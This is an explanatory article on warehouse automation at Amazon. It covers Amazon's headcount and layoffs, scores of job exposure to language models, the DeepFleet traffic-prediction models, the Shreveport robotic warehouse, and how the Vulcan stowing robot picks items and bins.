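# Warehouse automation, language models and Amazon's job cuts

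## What warehouse work consists of, and which parts software can do

Warehouse automation means using machines and software to receive, store, retrieve and ship goods with less human labour. Warehouses have used conveyor belts and barcode scanners for decades. The newer machines are mobile robots, which move shelves, carts or containers across the floor, and robot arms, which handle single items. Much of the debate about them concerns Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, which runs one of the largest warehouse networks in the world and builds its own robots. Language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text, can now write, answer questions, program and operate office software.

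News coverage often conflates Amazon's corporate layoffs with its warehouse automation. On 28 October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Amazon had begun layoffs under a plan to cut as many as 30,000 employees, and presented them as an early look at what AI could do to workforces. These were corporate employees in office jobs such as engineering, management or human resources. Six days earlier, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), published in Fortune, had discussed warehouse jobs. The nearest firm figure in that article was 160,000 American workers whom Amazon could avoid hiring. An avoided hire is a job that a company would have needed to fill without automation, so no one is dismissed.

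Amazon again both cut and added jobs in the autumn of 2026. In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail unit (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). That month it also announced 300,000 seasonal jobs in the United States, up from 250,000 a year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In December it laid off fewer than 1,000 office workers (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Amazon's published headcount has grown despite the layoffs.

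### Who works at Amazon

Amazon (2026) reported 1,595,000 full-time and part-time employees at the end of June 2026, 3% more than a year earlier and about twice the 798,000 of December 2019. The best breakdown of office and other staff dates from autumn 2025, when *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gave 350,000 corporate employees out of about 1.55 million, or 23%. Subtracting the 30,000 jobs cut between October 2025 and January 2026 leaves about 320,000, a fifth of the current total. This assumes that office hiring and departures otherwise balanced out, which is a guess.

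Everyone else, roughly 1.2 million people worldwide, is a front-line employee, working in warehouses, transport or stores. Amazon's entire American workforce, including office staff, also happens to number almost 1.2 million, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Staffing figures are more detailed for the United States, where federal law requires large employers to report their staff by job category. Amazon counted 1,192,263 American employees in October 2024.

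| Job category | Employees, October 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labourers and helpers | 721,635 | 60.5% |
| Professionals | 159,678 | 13.4% |
| Sales workers | 98,229 | 8.2% |
| Executives and managers | 87,658 | 7.4% |
| Operatives (mostly machine and vehicle operators) | 69,786 | 5.9% |
| Administrative support | 28,486 | 2.4% |
| Technicians, craft and service workers | 26,791 | 2.2% |

Amazon warns that these government categories differ from its own, and they are imprecise, since some of the managers run warehouses. Labourers and operatives together number about 791,000, two-thirds of the American total. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, gives a similar figure based on the injury reports that employers must send the government each year for each warehouse or delivery site with 20 or more staff. It puts the average workforce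 covered by Amazon's reports at 819,757 across 1,172 sites in 2024. The union coalition and the company have little reason to favour each other's figures, so an estimate of around 800,000 seems safe.

All of these counts leave out some workers. Amazon noted in its annual report for 2025 that it also uses independent contractors and temporary staff, whom its headcount excludes. Many of the drivers who deliver its parcels to customers work for contractors.

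With proportions like these, changes in office employment barely show in Amazon's total headcount. The company had 1,578,000 employees at the end of September 2025, before the layoffs began, and 1,575,000 at the end of March 2026, two months after it announced the last of the 30,000 cuts. Some of those laid off may still have been on the payroll in March. The cuts amounted to almost 10% of corporate staff, as the German broadcaster DW calculated, and about 2% of all employees.

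### One paperback's way through the building

A fulfilment centre is a warehouse where a company stores, picks and packs items for online orders. Suppose a publisher sends one a pallet of paperbacks. A truck backs up to a dock door and workers unload the cartons. Someone opens them, counts the books, scans a barcode and looks for damage. In *Stow*, Amazon's robotics engineers (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) explain that they left this check to a person even for items going to their newest robot, because a person notices a crushed box, an open package or an expired date and can work out what to do about it.

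Next a worker places the book on a storage shelf, which is called stowing. In Amazon's robotic warehouses the shelf is a pod, a four-sided fabric bookcase divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep things from falling out. Amazon deliberately scatters copies of the same item over many pods, so the paperback may end up between a phone case and a bag of socks. This packs the shelves more densely and makes it more likely that a copy is nearby when an order arrives. A single building can hold more than a million different items. According to Hudson and colleagues, people do more than 14 billion stows a year by hand, or about 38 million a day.

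Mobile robots, which navigate by markers on the floor, then carry the pod into a storage field where people seldom need to walk. When a customer orders the book, a robot brings the pod to a station at the edge of the field, where a worker picks the book (takes it out of storage) and drops it into a plastic tote. If the customer also ordered a lamp from another floor, the two items have to be brought together. A packer puts the order in a box or bag and seals it, the parcel gets a label, and a conveyor or robot sorts it by destination. Workers load it into a trailer, often bound for a smaller delivery station, where a driver collects it.

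Managers judge a station mainly by its units per hour, the number of items a person or machine handles in an hour, and its defects, the handling errors that need fixing. Defects include dropped items, creased covers, and books stored in a different bin from the one listed in the database. A misplaced book also wastes time later, when a picker looks for it in the wrong bin.

Each step involves sensing, deciding and then moving something, and the table below separates the three. "Manipulation" in the last column means grasping, moving and placing objects with a robot arm or hand.

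| Step | Sensing | Deciding | Doing | What the physical part takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | Position and weight of cartons in a stack | Which truck goes to which door, and when | Lift cartons out of the trailer | Manipulation |
| Check | Barcode, count, damage, expiry date | Whether the delivery matches the order | Open cartons, turn items over, set bad ones aside | Manipulation |
| Stow | Free space in a crowded bin | Which item goes in which bin | Push other items aside and insert the new one | Manipulation |
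| Store | Location of pods and robots | Where each pod stands and by which route it travels | Carry the pod | Mobile robot |
| Pick | The right item among its neighbours | Which copy to fetch for which order | Draw the item out without spilling the rest | Manipulation, with a mobile robot to bring the pod |
| Combine | Which totes have arrived | Which items belong to one customer | Bring totes together and move items between them | Mobile robot or conveyor for totes, manipulation for items |
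| Pack | Size and fragility | Box or bag, and how big | Insert, seal, label | Manipulation or a packing machine |
| Sort | Address label | Which route the parcel takes | Divert it to the right chute or cart | Conveyor or mobile robot, with manipulation to feed it |
| Load | Free space in the cart or trailer | What goes in first | Stack parcels | Manipulation, with a mobile robot for whole carts |
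| Deliver | Traffic, house numbers, the dog | Order of the stops | Drive, then carry the parcel to the door | A self-driving vehicle and manipulation |

Software can make nearly every choice in the deciding column, and in large warehouses it already makes most of them. At an Amazon station, for example, a screen shows the picker the next item and its bin. But software alone can't complete any of the ten steps. Storage is the only step a mobile robot can complete alone, because the pods have a standard shape, the floor is flat and the robot never touches the items. Most of the other steps involve handling items by hand, and the items come in millions of kinds. Robots have long struggled with the contact and clutter this involves.

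Even if Amazon connected the best available language model to everything in the building, the paperback would stay in the trailer until somebody lifted it out.

### How researchers score jobs for language models

Economists define a job's exposure to a technology as the share of the job's tasks that the technology could do or speed up. A job with high exposure won't necessarily be cut. Workers might get twice as much done and the employer might sell twice as much, or the tool might be too expensive or unreliable to use.

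Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, a team that included OpenAI staff, set the pattern for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They took the task lists that the US Department of Labor keeps for each occupation and asked human raters, and separately the model GPT-4, one question about each task. Would a language model cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality? If the model alone would do that, the task counted as directly exposed (E1). If it would do so only with extra software built around it, the task fell into a weaker class (E2). Everything else was unexposed (E0). Their middle measure for an occupation gives the weaker class half weight:

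exposure = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and two E2, scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The team estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Jobs that involve a lot of writing and programming scored high.

The Labor Department's task list for people who move freight and stock by hand includes carrying goods to and from loading docks, sorting cargo, reading work orders and recording how many units they have moved. A language model saves no time on the carrying, but it could speed up the work orders and record-keeping, particularly with a scanner attached. The job therefore scores low on the rubric, though not zero, and nearly all the remaining work is lifting. Packers and stockers score about the same. A programmer's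 listed tasks are writing, testing, correcting and documenting code, and a language model could speed up nearly all of them.

These scores rested on judgement about what a model could do, while later researchers looked at how people used one. *Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the work activities that make up each occupation, and took account of how often the chatbot succeeded. Customer service representatives scored near the top, together with interpreters and writers. Operators of industrial trucks and tractors, the category that covers forklift drivers, were among the forty occupations with the lowest scores. A study of chat logs could hardly have found much use by forklift drivers, who don't type to a chatbot while driving, but their low score is probably accurate anyway.

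The most recent of these measures comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combines the older task scores with records of how people use Claude at work, giving more weight to uses where the model does a task outright than to uses where it assists. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at about 75% of their tasks. Data entry clerks were at 67%, and customer service representatives were also near the top. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, had no measurable coverage. Microsoft and Anthropic both sell the products they studied, which is a reason for some caution about the high scores but much less of a reason to doubt the low ones.

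Which jobs look easiest to automate depends on the technology considered. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated the probability that computer-controlled equipment, including robots, would be able to take over each of 702 occupations within perhaps a decade or two. Hand movers of freight and stock got 0.85, stock clerks and order fillers 0.64, and hand packers 0.38. Programmers got 0.48 and developers of application software 0.04. The paper rated some office work as highly automatable, with general office clerks at 0.96, but it rated carrying boxes as far easier to automate than designing software. On present evidence, it badly underestimated how easily software design could be automated. Whether it was also wrong about carrying boxes depends on what robots can do, which language-model scores don't measure.

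The 2023 scores are also out of date, but in the other direction. The rubric measured whether a model would help a person finish a task sooner. Current models can carry out long chains of steps in software with little help, so a score that once suggested a programmer would work faster may now mean that a model can do a good part of the programmer's job. The same is not true of packers, because their unexposed tasks are physical.

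### What language models can do in a warehouse

Warehouses still produce a good deal of office work, much of it done by people who also run the floor. For example, employers must log each injury and illness, and the Strategic Organizing Center counted 39,062 at Amazon's American sites in 2024. A language model can turn a supervisor's spoken account into a draft report, prompt for missing details and file the form. It can also help with shift handovers, training notes, translations for crews with several first languages, and letters to suppliers about repeated deliveries of crushed cartons.

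In forecasting and scheduling, "AI" can mean either specialised software or language models. Statistical models trained on past sales predict how many paperbacks Ohio will order next week, and optimisation software draws up rosters. Both are older than language models and better at the arithmetic, but a language model can make them easier to use. It can read a worker's message about a sick child, turn it into a change request for the roster program and explain the new shift in ordinary words. It can also write code to connect two systems that nobody had time to join. This clerical help could be valuable with 300,000 seasonal workers to place in a few weeks, though it saves far more time for planners and personnel staff than for pickers.

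Customer service is where a model can come closest to taking over a whole job. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the model reads the message, looks up the tracking record, and sends a refund or a replacement. If it sends a replacement, a person in a warehouse picks and packs it. Helping the sellers who trade through Amazon's site is similar work. Bishop found that customer service, seller support and retail engineering were among the teams that lost jobs in October 2026, which closely fits the exposure rankings.

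A fit of that kind doesn't establish the cause. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in a 2025 memo, quoted by GeekWire, that he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. But after the first big round of Amazon's 2025 and 2026 corporate job cuts, he described that round as "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Both statements are about office staff, not the warehouse workers who stow and pick.

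The last use, giving instructions to machines, is the closest to physically handling goods. A shift manager could tell a fleet of mobile robots in plain English to clear the totes by door nine before the four o'clock truck, and a language model could translate that into commands for the software that directs them. This would save the manager from using a menu or calling an engineer, but it wouldn't give the robots new abilities. Engineers are also trying a more ambitious approach, the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. These models do apply the methods behind language models to handling objects, and the test is whether a robot arm can put a paperback in a bin without creasing it, several hundred times an hour.

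## Mobile robots and Amazon's Shreveport warehouse

Storage is the only step of a paperback's journey that a mobile robot can complete alone, and Amazon automated it first. Until 2012, its warehouse workers walked the aisles and took products from tall shelves, sometimes using a printout to find the right one, according to BloombergQuint. That year Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that made squat robots for moving shelves. Amazon paid $775 million, according to *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (Weise, 2025), a New York Times report that drew on interviews and internal Amazon documents.

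The robots look like large hockey pucks. They drive under the pods, lift them and bring them to a standing worker. This ended miles of walking per shift, but people still had to reach for the items.

Amazon had to redesign its buildings for this system. One of the first that it built around the robots opened in Kent, Washington, in 2016. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, described a tour of the building in July 2026 for the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. Robots called Hercules, which descend from Kiva's machines, bring pods to stations on four floors, and the site can handle more than a million items a day. People still unload the trucks onto a conveyor and stow and pick items by hand, so the building divides work between people and robots much as Kiva's system did.

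A Hercules robot can lift 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms), so it needs to keep clear of people. According to Amazon, employees who work near the robots wear a vest that creates a wireless zone around them. A robot that comes within range slows down and stops until the person moves away.

### Predicting robot traffic

Hundreds of robots on one floor get in each other's way. When one waits at a crossing, the robot behind it waits too, and a picker elsewhere in the building can be left idle because no pod has arrived. A central program assigns the robots' tasks and tries to prevent these jams. In June 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, a group of AI models that predict robot traffic.

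In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon's robotics engineers treat a warehouse floor as a network of positions joined by permitted moves. At any moment each robot has a position, a heading and a destination, and is either loaded or empty. It can then go forward some number of positions, turn, load, unload or wait. The engineers trained their models on records of real traffic from floors where robots carry pods and floors where they carry single parcels to chutes.

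They built four versions. The most accurate one predicts one robot's next action at a time, based on the robot's last few moves, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest positions and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods and chargers. An ordinary program then checks whether the positions ahead are free and makes the robot wait if another robot has reserved them. Repeating this for every robot predicts how the whole floor will change over time. This version learned from about 5 million robot-hours of traffic, which a thousand robots working around the clock would take seven months to produce.

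To test the models, the engineers set aside seven days of traffic data from seven floors and had each one predict the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead.

| Version | What it works from | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked positions | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
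| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a kind of picture | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size. The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

share lost = (actual travel time − travel time with no other robots in the way) ÷ actual travel time

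If a set of trips takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the share of time lost to delay is 20%. An error of 3.4% would give an estimate of roughly 19% or 21%. The image-floor version, with an error of 187%, would put it at about 57%, and it projected robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The best model's position error of nearly nine metres seems too large for steering a single robot, but it got the total delay nearly right, which matters more for spotting jams. The four versions differ so much in size and training data that the ranking is only a rough guide to which design is best.

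According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, Amazon trained a model of its robots because it can estimate the outcome quickly. Amazon already has the software that controls the robots, but a faithful simulation of a couple of thousand of them couldn't run fast enough to be useful, and the fleet's planning software already uses all the computing time available.

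DeepFleet resembles a language model mainly in how engineers train it. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and most versions of DeepFleet learn by predicting a robot's next action. Both use the transformer, a type of neural network that calculates how much each earlier item matters to the next one. The two DeepFleet versions that engineers tested at several sizes also improved with scale, as language models do. Predicting words gave chatbots many abilities that nobody had trained separately, and Amazon hopes that predicting robots' moves will likewise produce a model that can handle many traffic problems.

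DeepFleet differs from a language model as much as it resembles one. Its training data contain positions, headings and loads but no text, so people cannot ask it questions or give it orders. Robots also all move at once, so there is no obvious way to write their movements as a sequence, the way words are written. The engineers therefore tried four ways of doing it.

Amazon said at the launch that DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. That figure is hard to check because the tests in *DeepFleet* measure the accuracy of the predictions, not time saved. Amazon Science said the models were already helping to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but it described congestion forecasting as their first use and assigning robots to particular errands as a longer-term goal. If the 10% figure is right, pods would arrive sooner or Amazon could move the same goods with fewer robots,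 but the picker's task would stay the same.

### What the million robots are

When it announced DeepFleet, Amazon also said that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a fulfilment centre in Japan, and that its robots worked in more than 300 facilities. It didn't break the total down by type. The three robots it named, Hercules, Pegasus and Proteus, are all mobile. Pegasus carries single parcels on a small conveyor belt, and Proteus moves carts. Robot arms are probably a small part of the total. Even Amazon's most automated large warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, has just over 70, according to *Automation reaches new heights at the 2.5-million-square-foot Shreveport facility*, by the local radio station 710 KEEL.

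It is also unclear whether the million includes robots that Amazon has since retired. "Deployed" could mean every robot it has ever put to work, and the company has used several generations of robots since 2012. Weise made the stronger claim that Amazon has a million robots at work.

News reports compared the figure with Amazon's headcount. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon just deployed its one-millionth robot in its warehouses* noted that the company had 1.56 million employees and predicted that robots would soon outnumber them. The comparison doesn't reveal much about jobs, because a robot that carries shelves does only part of a worker's old task. Jassy told shareholders in April 2026 that Amazon was still "in the early stages" with robotics, and he listed grasping among the areas it would keep working on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company was also considering selling its robots to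 other firms.

### Proteus and STARK

Proteus can move among people without the separation that Hercules needs. It works in the dock areas of fulfilment centres, where it takes carts of packed orders towards the trucks. A cart can weigh almost 400 kilograms, and employees would otherwise push it. In June 2026 Amazon counted 25 American sites with Proteus. (The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) gave 24.)

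That month Amazon also presented a new version that takes requests in ordinary language and can work throughout a building. The company was still testing it in its laboratories and planned to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, said the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing."

That description combines language, scheduling and navigation. The language part turns a manager's request into a task that the robot's software can use. Scheduling ranks that task against the other errands. Navigation then involves knowing where the robot is, choosing a route, stopping for a person who steps out from behind a pallet, and lining up with the cart. This breakdown is partly guesswork, since Amazon said only that the new ability came from advances in AI.

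The Proteus robots already in service navigate without conversational requests. The Next Web's *Amazon's new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026) notes that the new version drops the programming interface. This could let more staff direct robots. The main labour saving would come from letting Proteus leave the dock to meet containers as they arrive and carry them between stations. That depends mostly on navigating busier and less predictable parts of the building.

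At the same event, Amazon also showed STARK, a robot arm that lifts full totes off a conveyor and puts them on carts, which is repetitive heavy lifting when people do it. According to The Robot Report, the arm is made by FANUC and limits its own force and power so that it can work beside people. Amazon first tried STARK in Barcelona and planned to have it at 15 European sites by 2027. Totes are among the easiest objects in the warehouse for a robot to handle because they come in standard shapes and the arm doesn't have to touch what is inside them.

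Both machines take over work between the packing table and the truck. Amazon announced them alongside a plan to spend more than €10 billion on its European fulfilment operations and add 25,000 workers to its fulfilment centres there in the coming years.

### Inside the Shreveport building

Amazon opened the Shreveport fulfilment centre in autumn 2024. Fortune (2024) described it as the first of Amazon's twelfth-generation warehouses and the first to run eight robot systems in one building. It has five floors and more than 3 million square feet (about 280,000 square metres).

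The central system is Sequoia, which has room for more than 30 million items in containers on several levels. When a worker needs the paperback, mobile robots and robot arms bring its container to a station at a height between the worker's mid-thigh and mid-chest, which spares people much of the bending and stretching. After the worker picks the book, an arm called Sparrow can gather the items of an order, and machines help to pack them. An arm called Robin then sorts the parcels, another called Cardinal stacks them in carts, and Proteus takes the carts to the dock.

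Amazon wrote of thousands of mobile robots in Sequoia alone, but Weise put the building's total at 1,000. Different dates or definitions may explain the gap.

Weise reported that people barely touch an item once it is in its package. Most of the remaining handling comes earlier, when people stow and pick at the Sequoia stations and do some of the packing. Others look after the machines. People probably still load the trailers, since Proteus stops at the dock. Fortune saw workers move finished orders onto the trucks at the previous generation of warehouse. In WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, the manager of a large Delaware site where Amazon was adding robots to carry containers to the dock door said that an employee would do the loading.

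Sparrow, a robotic arm, is the system closest to replacing a picker's hands. Amazon said at the opening that it could handle more than 200 million different products, and Fortune concluded that it could replace human hands "just fine" for that selection. Amazon's figure counts only the kinds of product the arm can grip. The company gave no speed or defect rate with the figure, and it still designed the building around stations where people pick.

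### How many people Shreveport needs

Louisiana promised more than 1,000 full-time jobs when it announced the project, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Gov. Edwards Announces New Amazon Robotics Facility In Shreveport*. At the opening, Amazon expected to employ 2,500 people once the site was fully running. A year later, Weise gave the number as 2,000. The warehouse brought Shreveport more jobs than the state had promised, but it may still employ far fewer people than a similar building with fewer machines.

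Weise also reported that in 2024 Shreveport employed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation, and that Amazon expected it to employ about half as many in 2026, with more robots, as it would without them.

If the warehouse's 2,000 workers are a quarter fewer than it would have needed without robots, it would have needed about 2,670 (2,000 ÷ 0.75), and Amazon avoided hiring about 670 people. This is a rough estimate, because the staff count dates from a year after the figure of a quarter. If the forecast reduction of half is correct, its effect on staff numbers depends on how much the building ships. If the warehouse would still need 2,670 people without robots, the staff would fall to about 1,330. If it shipped so many more goods that it would need 5,000 people without robots, the staff would rise to 2,500, the number Amazon planned at the opening.

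Both comparisons come from internal Amazon documents seen by the New York Times. Amazon has no identical warehouse without robots to compare with Shreveport, so someone at the company had to estimate how many people one would need. The robotics team had a reason to make the savings look large, having written in its 2025 strategy plan that it was confident it could "flatten Amazon's hiring curve". Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and showed the view of one group inside the company. That reply weakens them as a statement of company policy but doesn't dispute the Shreveport figures. The company-wide projection of 160,000 avoided hires is based on the same kind of estimate.

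Weise also doesn't specify what "without automation" means. It could mean a warehouse where people walk the aisles, as before 2012, or one like Kent, where robots already bring the pods. In the first case, Kiva's robots had already made part of the one-quarter saving possible, and Shreveport adds less than the figure suggests. In the second, the whole saving comes from the new systems.

Amazon emphasises the technical jobs that robots create, and said that sites like Shreveport need 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Weise counted more than 160 robotics technicians there, earning at least $24.45 an hour, while pay for regular hourly workers started at $19.50. The technical jobs pay better, but there are too few of them to replace 670 others. For a 30% increase to do that, the maintenance and engineering staff would have to number about 2,900, more than the building's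 entire workforce.

### Copies and conversions

Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, starting with a large warehouse in Virginia Beach that opened in 2025, Weise reported. The evidence from 2026 is patchier. In July, *Amazon preps robotics-equipped sorting warehouse in Texas* (Stroh, 2026) reported plans for a building in Georgetown, Texas, where robots will bring items to employees. At about 249,000 square feet, it would be a twelfth of Shreveport's size, and bringing goods to a standing worker is Kiva's idea from 2012. The spread of Proteus to 25 sites is better evidence that parts of the design are being copied, though moving carts at the dock is only one part.

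Amazon said at Shreveport's opening that it had designed the new systems for existing buildings as well as new ones. One conversion is at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, where the warehouse had roughly 4,000 workers in 2025. An internal analysis cited by Weise projected that after the conversion the site would handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. With 1,200 fewer, it would handle 57% more items per worker (1.10 ÷ 0.70 = 1.57). Amazon said that the final headcount could change and that some converted sites would end up with more employees.

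Automation let Amazon create fewer jobs at Shreveport than it otherwise would have, whereas at Stone Mountain it would eliminate existing jobs. According to the longer text of Weise's article, Amazon planned no layoffs at Stone Mountain and intended to let the workforce shrink as people left, while relying more on temporary staff. Such a plan mostly hurts people who would have applied for jobs. One of them, a 28-year-old man who lived nearby, passed Amazon's first screening early in 2025 but then saw no opening at the warehouse for five months.

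## The robot that stows items on Amazon's shelves

Even at Shreveport, people put arriving items into storage and take ordered items out by hand. In May 2025, Amazon presented Vulcan, a robot for both jobs, at an event in Dortmund, Germany. Vulcan is two machines with different tools, one for stowing and one for picking. Amazon called it its first robot with a sense of touch, meaning that sensors on its arms measure how hard the tools press on whatever they touch.

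The stowing robot has the fuller published record. *Stow*, by Hudson and colleagues, describes it and reports on 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. The paper doesn't use the name Vulcan, but Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* presents it as the research behind the stowing version. All the figures come from Amazon's own engineers, and BTW Media noted in July 2026 that independent comparisons remained scarce because Amazon both develops these machines and is their main customer. The paper does describe failures in detail, and they greatly affect how much labour the robot saves.

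### Why crowded bins are hard for robots

Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly for work that avoids unplanned contact. A welding robot, for example, moves through empty space to a point an engineer fixed in advance. Aaron Parness, who leads the Vulcan project, contrasted this with how a person picks up a coin, by touching the table first and then sliding their fingers along it until they reach the coin. Stowing needs similar contact, because nobody can push a paperback into a full bin without touching the items around it.

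The pods add to the difficulty. They are a metre wide and about 2.5 metres tall, and a typical bin holds two to eight items, according to *Vulcan Pick*, a paper by Park, Kulick and colleagues on the picking machine. The elastic bands across the bins are 5 centimetres wide, and their position shifts from one stow to the next. They are made of translucent mesh, which partly obscures a camera's view of the items. A lip about an inch high runs along the bottom of the opening. The bands, the lip and the items already inside leave little room for a robot's hand, let alone a camera beside it.

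New kinds of items keep arriving, so engineers can't measure each one in advance, and Amazon's records give only approximate weights and dimensions. Items also react differently to a push. A bagged T-shirt squashes, a hardback slides, and a ridged plastic package can jam everything next to it.

Amazon opened the problem to outside teams in a series of contests from 2015 to 2017. In the first, a robot had to pick items from a warehouse shelf without human control. Correll, Bekris and colleagues surveyed the 26 teams that took part in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). In the last contest, a robot had 15 minutes to take 10 specified items out of a container of 32 and put them into three cardboard boxes in a set order. Teams could train their software on half of the items beforehand and saw the others only 45 minutes before the run. According to Park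 and colleagues, the winning machine succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, which comes to about 86 successful picks an hour.

Many of the contest robots held items by suction. A suction cup works only where the item has enough surface to seal the pipe, as *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) explains, and it can crease a book by pulling on the cover. Most teams therefore combined suction with a pinching gripper. Their robots handled tens of kinds of item, while a warehouse has millions. Researchers had also paid less attention to dropped and damaged goods, which cost a retailer money.

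### One stow, step by step

Amazon's engineers divided the job among several specialised machines instead of building one hand to do everything. Each person who checks arriving items also feeds three robots, taking the items out of their totes, setting aside those the robots can't handle (liquids, for example) and laying the rest flat on a conveyor belt.

The belt carries the items to the buffer, a wall of 32 slots beside each robot. A small lift with its own belts stores and fetches them, and a full cycle takes eight seconds on average. The buffer lets the robot choose which item to stow next. If it had to stow items in order of arrival, it would often be holding a large box in front of a pod with only narrow gaps. With 32 items of different shapes waiting, one will probably fit somewhere.

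When a mobile robot brings a pod, cameras photograph all of its bins. The cameras work in pairs, 10 centimetres apart, and an object appears at a slightly different place in each of the two images. The size of that shift gives the distance:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift

Nearby things shift more than distant ones. The elastic bands interfere with this method because they lie in front of everything else. The engineers trained a neural network on images of bins with and without bands to estimate distances as if the bands weren't there. Its average error was 1.16 centimetres, compared with 2.14 centimetres for a method that used a single image. Other networks outline the bins, the bands and the individual items.

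The software then estimates how much free space each bin has and how much more the robot could create. Suppose a bin 30 centimetres wide holds a 10-centimetre box and three books, each 4 centimetres thick. The contents take up 22 centimetres, leaving 8, which may be split into gaps too narrow for another item. Pushing everything to one side would join those gaps.

This calculation treats the contents as rigid, but some items, such as a bag of socks, can be compressed. Estimates from images alone were too low by 3.6 centimetres on average. If the robot was the last to stow in that bin, the software can also use the force and position measurements from that visit. It subtracts the width of the stowed item from the space that the push opened up. This almost eliminated the average error, but individual estimates still varied by more than 3 centimetres around the true value, which can determine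 whether a paperback fits.

After the software chooses an item and a bin, the lift brings the item out of the buffer. A foam disc presses on it and spins it on the belt until it points the right way. For a book, that means the title will face out of the bin so a picker can find it.

The gripper has two flat paddles, each with a small built-in conveyor belt. The belts roll the item in between the paddles and later out into the bin, so the gripper can stay outside. While the gripper collects the item, another arm takes less than three seconds to slide a hook behind the elastic bands and pull them out of the way. If the bin needs more room, the gripper extends a thin aluminium plank, which Amazon Science compares to a kitchen spatula, and uses it to push the contents aside. Force sensors measure the resistance so that the control software can limit the push before it damages anything.

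The engineers programmed five ways of filling a bin. Two use space that is already free, by inserting the item upright or laying it flat on top of others. The other three use the plank, which gets past the item nearest the wall by sliding in directly, wedging its way down from above, or first pushing that item deeper into the bin.

Before the item leaves the gripper, the software compares its width with the gap the plank has opened. If the gap is too small, the item goes back to the buffer. It also goes back if it hits something on the way in and the paddles detect that they are still holding it. These failures only waste time, so the software can attempt tight fits.

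People use one hand to move the bands and the bin's contents and the other to slide the new item in, often pushing it against the items beside it to make room. A person is still faster than the robot inside the bin, according to Hudson and colleagues. The robot makes up much of the difference because its arms work at the same time.

### How the software chooses an item and a bin

A full buffer and a pod with 52 bins allow up to 1,664 pairings of item and bin (32 × 52), before counting the different ways of inserting. The software discards those that won't fit or that break a rule, such as keeping heavy items off the high shelves. It compares the others by how they would affect the robot's units per hour:

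expected rate = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + s) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + f)

N is the number of items the robot has stowed so far in a given period, and T is the time it took. The next attempt succeeds with probability p. A successful attempt takes time s and adds one item, while a failed attempt takes time f and adds none.

Suppose the robot has stowed 20 items in 300 seconds, a rate of 240 an hour. In the warehouse, inserting an item into free space worked 91% of the time and took about 11 seconds, or 18 when the robot had to take the item back. The formula gives an expected rate of about 242 an hour after this attempt, slightly above the current average. Sweeping the contents aside first worked only 67% of the time and took about 14 seconds, or 20 when it failed. The expected rate is then about 236 an hour, so the software would choose the free space.

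Sweeping can still be worthwhile when no free space remains, because the alternative is to send the pod away. Exchanging pods takes about 6 seconds, and sending one away without a new item wastes at least 12 seconds. Sweeping also packs the shelves more densely, which Amazon needs to keep a wide selection in one building. The robot added eight items per pod on average.

The formula needs an accurate estimate of p. The engineers' original method ranked the five ways of inserting an item by how often each had worked before, and put the largest item into the smallest space that would hold it. They later trained a model to estimate p for each item and bin. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, with each chart correcting the errors left by those before it. The questions cover features such as the headroom above the item and the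 available width. To get informative training data, the engineers let the software choose at random or accept tighter fits in up to 5% of cases.

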